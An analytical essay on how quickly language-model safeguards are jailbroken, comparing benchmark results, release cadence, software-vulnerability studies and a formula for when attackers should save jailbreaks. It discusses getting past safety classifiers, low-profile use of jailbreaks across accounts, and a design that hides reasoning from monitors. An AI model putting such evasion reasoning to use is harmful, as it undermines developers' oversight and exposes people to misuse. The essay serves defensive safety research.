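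Scores have also reached the maximum on one of OpenAI's prompt injection tests. On known attacks planted in connected services, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.998. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored the maximum of 1, so that test can't detect any further improvement. On a second set, with stronger attacks in much the same format, scores rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models clearly got better at resisting these kinds of attack, but a perfect score on the easier test doesn't mean the problem is solved.

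### A smaller gap that may not be progress

A new version of a benchmark can also seem to show progress when its makers have changed the test. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, measures how much jailbreaks raise the share of unsafe answers compared with plain requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests and report results for 11 attacks. An answer counted as unsafe if it treated the harmful act as acceptable or gave specific help with it. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. In version 0.5, from October 2025, the gap was 19.8 points.

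Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as a year of safety progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions. The choice of models alone could account for most of the drop. The three smaller models in the new version had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old result. For the five large ones, the average works out at roughly zero:

(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) ÷ 5 ≈ −0.5

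Three of the large models, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to plain requests. They may have recognized the format of a familiar jailbreak and refused any request inside it. That would stop these attacks, but it could also block harmless requests in the same format and would help little against unfamiliar formats. Or the models may not have understood some of the disguised requests, or the judge may have misread some of the answers. The study can't separate these explanations.

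The judge, an automated system that uses several language models, also makes the percentages uncertain. On a set of answers labeled by people, it rated 16.4% of the unsafe answers safe and 37.9% of the safe answers unsafe. If it had misjudged safe answers that often across the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would have scored 37.9% unsafe, about twice the reported average under attack. The judge must therefore have made fewer errors on the full benchmark than on the labeled answers, proportionally, but we don't know how many fewer. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to compare models.

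### Jailbroken within days

Claims that someone has jailbroken a new model often appear soon after its launch and can seem to contradict the developer's own tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) is one example. A headline like this could be true of a model that gave one offensive answer, did one task it should have refused, or had no working safeguards left.

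Davies attributes much of the confusion to differences in protection between subjects. A developer may report strong results for biological weapons, where it has added special protection, and on launch day someone may post a toxic answer on a subject that lacks it. Both are accurate, but the post doesn't show how hard it would be to get help with a weapon.

Amazon's researchers reported the best publicly documented early jailbreak of Fable 5. "Jailbroken within days" would be a fair description of it even if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

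FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 doesn't refute the Amazon report, because FAR.AI looked only for universal jailbreaks and ran its test in the week of July 13, after Anthropic had blocked Amazon's method. To judge a launch-week jailbreak claim, a reader needs to know which subject it concerns, how many requests the method works on, whether the answers are better than an older model's, and whether the company has changed its safeguards since.

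The number of days a model lasts before someone jailbreaks it is also a poor measure of robustness, because it depends on how many people try. If 10,000 people each spent half an hour trying to break a popular new model in its first weekend, that would total 5,000 hours, about 700 times as long as AISI's expert needed for the later of its two systems. A less popular model with weaker safeguards could last for months because few people tried. Showing that a new model is harder or easier to jailbreak than its predecessor requires testing both with similar effort, but launch-week claims rarely include a count of failed attempts or a test of the older model.

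## Do frequent releases hold back defenders more than attackers?

Frequent releases probably hold defenders back when each new model loses much of the old one's protection. They matter much less when a company changes only a little with each release. A new model sets attackers back too, but with language models they have often caught up within hours or days. In ordinary software, finding the first flaw in a new version typically takes months.

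### How often new models come out

The table uses release dates from the research group Epoch AI, except for the date of GPT-5.6's public launch, which comes from Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks's *AISN #77* (2026).

| Models | Release dates | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 | August 7, November 13 and December 11, 2025; March 5, April 23 and July 9, 2026 | 98, 28, 84, 49, 77 |
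| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | May 22, August 5 and November 24, 2025; February 5, April 16 and May 28, 2026 | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version), 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | June 17 and November 18, 2025; February 19, 2026 | 154, 93 |

On average, OpenAI replaced its main model every 67 days, Anthropic every 74 and Google every 124. The table leaves out smaller and specialized models, such as Claude Sonnet, Gemini Flash and GPT-5.3 Codex, so the companies' safety teams had to prepare for more launches than it shows.

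Even more models came out in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, three Gemini 4 models between November 10 and 18, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, also reports that OpenAI and Google updated their main models in the same week.

Companies have a strong reason to keep releasing models frequently. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

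Many of these launches are point releases, though, so the dates overstate how often a company has to rebuild its safeguards from the beginning.

### Testing time, delays and old versions

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI sometimes gave its safety testers less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3. All three articles repeat the same Financial Times report, which covered safety testing in general, not just tests with jailbreaks.

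The biggest launches now typically get more than a few days of testing. Outside red-teamers had more than a month with GPT-5.6. OpenAI first released the model only to trusted partners, at the US government's request. The administration approved a broad launch only after further testing, according to an Axios report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic’s Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes*. Google delayed Gemini 3 Deep Think for safety evaluations in late 2025, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*.

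OpenAI held back parts of its next flagship, Astra, for several weeks to build and test stronger protections, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026). OpenAI opened the most advanced cybersecurity features only to vetted users at first. Anthropic similarly offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organizations it has verified and to some business customers. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards.

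A new release doesn't remove the old one, either. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027. If it keeps every main model for a year and releases one every two and a half months, about five will be available at any time, and an attacker can choose the weakest. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of being open to a particular jailbreak. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one was open to it would be

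1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Models from one company share many strengths and weaknesses, so the real figure would be lower. The weakest of the five may also be an old model that can't help much with anything dangerous, but the safety team still has to watch all five.

### A simple formula for carry-over

A simple formula shows roughly how release pace and carry-over interact. It is only an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from a published study. Let E be the expert time to jailbreak just before a release, c the carry-over share, k the hours of robustness that defenders add per month, and T the months between releases. Just before the following release, the expert time will be

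E' = cE + kT

The first term is what survived the change of model, and the second is what the team has added since. Robustness stops rising once each release destroys as much as the team gained since the last one:

(1 − c)E = kT, so E = kT ÷ (1 − c)

With a gain of two hours a month, the formula gives:

| Carry-over share | Months between releases | Eventual level before a release | Level just after a release | Level after one year, starting from zero |
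|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 0.9 | 2 | 40 hours | 36 hours | 18.7 hours |
| 0.5 | 6 | 24 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours |

Raising the carry-over share from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the eventual level by five, while releasing a third as often only triples it. But the higher share takes much longer to reach its full effect. With a share of 0.9 and a release every two months, the team would need almost four years to get within 10% of the eventual level of 40 hours. After one year, the two changes produce about the same level.

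In the table, the carry-over share doesn't depend on the release interval, but a company that releases more often probably changes less each time. Suppose one big release every six months keeps half of the old robustness. If the company spreads the same changes over three releases, each one keeps about 79%, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.5. Robustness then eventually varies between 15.4 and 19.4 hours, instead of between 12 and 24. The average is nearly the same, but the low point is higher. On these assumptions, the total amount of change in a year holds defenders back, however many releases the company divides it into.

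Some changes are also much more damaging than others. According to Rediff, safety researchers objected to Astra because its design reportedly moves part of its reasoning from readable text into internal computation. A monitor that reads the reasoning would have less text to examine, even if the developer had changed nothing else. OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is trying to keep this kind of monitoring possible.

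### What the formula leaves out

The value of k is a guess, but Davies's comparison of two systems released six months apart provides a rough check. Experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and just over seven hours for the later one. If the later system had replaced the earlier one, k would be about 1.1 or 1.2 hours a month. The carry-over share barely affects this estimate, because the earlier system had so little robustness to lose. The systems may well have come from different companies, so the comparison supports only the order of magnitude of k.

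A more serious problem is that the formula adds a fixed number of hours each month, while improvement may instead multiply. A 40-fold rise in six months is about 1.85-fold a month, or 3.4-fold over two months. At that rate, with a release every two months, robustness would grow without limit as long as each new model kept more than about 29% of it. Two data points are too few to show which version is closer to the truth, but I doubt that anyone could keep up 40-fold gains every six months for long.

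The formula also uses one carry-over share for all defenses, although bans and written policies carry over much better than refusal training. It assumes that work on a model's safeguards begins at release, but developers start months earlier. It doesn't account for growth in the harm that each successful jailbreak could do.

The formula's biggest omission is the attacker. When a model stays in use for a year, attackers have that long to study it. The formula counts only the robustness the defender adds in that time, so a longer interval can only help the defender.

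### Three studies of ordinary software

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether old software is safer than new. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied this question in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first and release a version about every six months. They searched old source code to find which release had introduced each of 140 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker might exploit).

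The study covered 15 versions over 7.5 years. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in the first version, and at least 61% of the code in the last version also dated from the first. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the study used a statistical model to estimate that about two thirds of them had been found. Discovery was slow, with half of the flaws that were found taking more than two and a half years to find.

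Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities, so some of the decline could reflect fading interest. Shi, Zou and colleagues later followed OpenBSD to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became more secure, although newer developers didn't necessarily write safer code, which suggests much of the gain came from repairing old code. A repair lasts until someone rewrites that part of the program, so the carry-over share is very high.

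But attackers benefit from old code too. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) collected data on 700 releases of 38 popular products, including operating systems, browsers and server programs. They measured the time from each release to the first disclosure of an exploitable vulnerability, and from the first disclosure to the second. Ordinary bugs turn up fastest just after a release, so the researchers expected the first interval to be shorter.

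The first wait was longer than the second in 431 releases (62%). The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Clark and colleagues call the longer first wait the honeymoon effect and attribute it to the time attackers need to learn a new product. If people found flaws at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer about half the time, so the effect is real but not overwhelming.

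The effect was weaker when the new release reused old code. In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability also affected earlier versions, and the honeymoon ratio was nearly twice as high for new flaws. About a fifth of the first vulnerabilities were public before the product came out, because the developer had shipped a known flaw again. When the researchers included those cases, the median wait fell to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0, so the typical honeymoon disappeared.

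Firefox offered a more direct test of frequent releases. In 2011 its maker, Mozilla, began releasing a new version every six weeks. It also kept an extended-support version, which started from the same code but received little except security fixes. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) counted the vulnerabilities disclosed in the rapid-release and extended-support versions over the same period.

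Firefox's rapid versions added an average of 290,000 lines of code each, against 4,700 for each update of the extended-support version. Yet people disclosed 465 vulnerabilities in the rapid versions and 420 in the extended-support version. All 420 affected both. Only five of the other 45 came from newly released code, and people found those five during the six weeks when the version that introduced the code was current. Clark and colleagues conclude that frequent large changes kept attackers in the learning stage and gave Firefox repeated honeymoon periods.

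I think the comparison of totals is stronger than that conclusion. Six weeks is 42 days, and the median first vulnerability in the 2010 study took 110 days to be found, so most flaws in new code would have outlasted the version that introduced them and carried over into the next. According to the totals, changing far more code raised the number of disclosed vulnerabilities by only about 11%. This isn't evidence that rapid release reduced the number, and the totals leave out flaws that attackers found and kept to themselves.

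Frequent releases may also improve development and security review. Squarefree's *Rapid releases and security*, a blog post from inside the Firefox project, argues that developers stopped rushing half-finished features in before a deadline because the next release was only six weeks away, and that security reviews arrived steadily rather than twenty in one month.

### Do attackers get a slow start on a new language model?

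Language models share some of the conditions that shortened the honeymoon in software. A company usually trains a new model on much of the same text as the old one, using similar methods, so the new model may share some of the old one's weaknesses. An attacker who knows how to use one chatbot can also use the next without studying new source code, since both take requests in plain English.

The evidence so far is consistent with new models resisting jailbreaks for only a very short time after release. An automated search took about four hours to find new prompts for Gemma 4. AISI's experts, who had inside information, often jailbroke GPT-5.6 within hours. The government acted on Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 three days after the model's release. These attackers were unusually skilled or well equipped, and a casual user who relies on copied prompts may go much longer without finding one that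 works.

Defenders are also worse off than in ordinary software in one respect, because refusal training doesn't carry over when a developer trains a new model from scratch. OpenBSD's programmers could fix a flaw once and leave the code alone. New models can even be vulnerable to very common jailbreaks, much as software companies shipped known flaws again. The safeguard classifier is the part most like OpenBSD's code, since it can stay in use after the model is replaced.

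Data from ordinary users suggests that defenders have been making progress against attackers despite frequent releases. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) compared the complexity of jailbreak attempts and normal conversations, using measures such as variety of vocabulary and how well the text compresses. The jailbreak attempts weren't significantly more complex. Over time, they became neither more complex nor more toxic, while the models' answers became less toxic. According to the paper, these findings challenge the idea of an escalating arms race.

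That is reassuring about the average attacker, but we can't infer much from it about the best ones. A jailbreak doesn't need complicated wording to work, and a plain-language attack can do severe damage. An attacker with a really good jailbreak might also keep it secret.

### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, works out when it would make sense for attackers to save their best jailbreaks. Using a jailbreak risks exposing it, so an attacker may prefer to save it for a more capable model. But the longer the attacker waits, the more likely it is that the developer will fix the flaw it exploits or that someone else will report it.

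Let Δ be the wait in months and h the jailbreak's half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working. The chance that it survives the wait is 2^(−Δ/h). Let τ be the time in which model capability doubles. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value, so a jailbreak worth $100 now would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is then

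U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

To find the best wait, take the derivative and set it to zero:

1/τ − (ln 2 / h) × (1 + Δ/τ) = 0

Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The essay takes 4.3 months for τ, from measurements by the research organization METR of how long a task AI models can complete. That gives:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
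|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months or less | None | — | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |

Waiting looks less attractive when the last column is considered along with the waiting times. With a six-month half-life, an attacker who waits gains about 22% on average but has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. A criminal who needs money this month would probably not wait, while a government agency with many jailbreaks in reserve could accept the risk.

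If attackers are holding back jailbreaks, today's incidents make safeguards look stronger than they are. The essay considers it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as others do with unpublished software flaws, but it gives no evidence of a stockpile. It adds that some people who could build strong attacks may not have bothered yet, because the models aren't useful enough to them. Expert tests are less affected by this problem, because a company or government pays the testers to report what they find.

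### How long does a jailbreak last?

The answer depends on the half-life, which nobody has measured for jailbreaks. The essay mentions an estimate that the median unpublished software flaw survives for about five years. With a five-year half-life, the formula gives a best wait of nearly seven years, which can't be right for a language model because the company will have replaced it many times by then.

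Jailbreaks don't fade smoothly either. They're most likely to stop working when a company updates its safeguards or releases a new model, and models improve in steps as well. It is more realistic to ask whether an attacker should wait for the next release. If s is the chance that the jailbreak survives it, waiting pays when

s × (1 + T/τ) > 1

With a release every two and a half months, s has to be above 63%, but with one every 13 months it only has to be about 25%, because the new model would be much more capable.

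The Gemma experiments give a rough idea of s. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and, by Epoch AI's dates, Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026, about 13 months later. Saved prompts kept about 7% of their success rate and a fresh search with the same program kept about 36%. If those figures are treated as chances of survival, and if Gemma improved as fast as the leading models, then:

saved prompt: 0.07 × 4.0 ≈ 0.3

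technique: 0.36 × 4.0 ≈ 1.4

An attacker is therefore better off using up a prompt optimized for one model and saving a technique he can adapt. This calculation is loose because an average success rate across many harmful requests doesn't measure whether one good jailbreak survives. There is no comparable measurement for the more common case of a point release after two or three months. A persona trick might easily exceed 63%, while a cipher might not.

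A method for getting past a safeguard classifier could last longer than either if the company reuses the classifier, and the method would become more valuable with each more capable model.

The conclusions also depend on the essay's assumption about how misuse value grows with capability. If value doubled with every doubling of capability, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months should wait indefinitely, since each further month would be worth more than the last. If value levels off because a model is already good enough for the fraud he plans, he shouldn't wait at all. The essay notes that its assumption could be wrong in either direction.

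It also assumes that an attacker must either use a jailbreak now or save it for later. Someone who uses one rarely, from several accounts and on requests that attract little attention, may get some value from it now and still have it when the next model arrives. Attackers are therefore less likely to hold a jailbreak back completely, but a few careful uses would be almost as hard for a defender to notice as an unused jailbreak.

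### Longer tests, overlap and conditions for release

The most obvious remedy is to give safety teams more time before each launch. Suppose experts need seven hours to jailbreak the current model, and the safety team can raise that time by two hours with each month of work. A successor that keeps 90% of that robustness needs about 11 days of work to match the current model, while one that keeps half needs more than seven weeks. Time before launch is especially valuable because defenders can study the model while most attackers can't reach it. A limited release to vetted users extends that advantage and shows the company how real customers behave.

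Seven weeks is about as long as a typical model stays on top of Epoch AI's index, so a company that waited that long while its rivals didn't could miss its entire lead. That makes long voluntary test periods hard to sustain. In the summer of 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back. Altman has since said OpenAI is "slowing things as needed" on the models after Astra, which leaves the company to judge what is needed.

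Another option is to let old and new versions overlap, so that businesses can test the new one before they depend on it. Squarefree's *Archive for the 'Rapid release' Category* (2011) concedes that Firefox's rapid releases removed this overlap for people who manage computers for large organizations. Mozilla then supported each extended-support version for 12 weeks after its replacement came out, according to a page from the Swiss university EPFL, but warned that it would be less secure because it received fixes only for serious flaws.

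AI companies already keep old models available well after releasing new ones. This overlap protects customers from a safety regression, since a bank that finds the new model easier to jailbreak can stay on the old one, but it also gives attackers more versions to choose from. Overlap is therefore safest when the company applies every safeguard update to the old versions too, which is practical for classifiers and account checks but expensive for refusal training.

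A company could also make the release date depend on the results of safeguard tests, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already does in part. Unlike a fixed waiting period, this would cause a long delay only when the safeguards haven't carried over well to the new model. It would also give developers a reason to build safeguards that survive a change of model.

The difficulty is choosing a condition that a model can meet and a tester can measure. A rule against any universal jailbreak would have blocked every system AISI has tested. A rule that experts must need at least as long as they did on the previous model is more realistic, but luck is still a problem. With a constant chance of success per hour, even the average of ten independent attempts has a standard error of about 32%:

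1 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.32

A test like that could detect the loss of most of a model's protection but would often miss the loss of a fifth of it.

The test also has to include harmless requests, or a company could pass it by blocking nearly everything and then loosen the safeguards after launch. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks legitimate requests about 55% less often than Fable 5.1. The classifier could have become more accurate or just more lenient, and only attacking both versions would show which.
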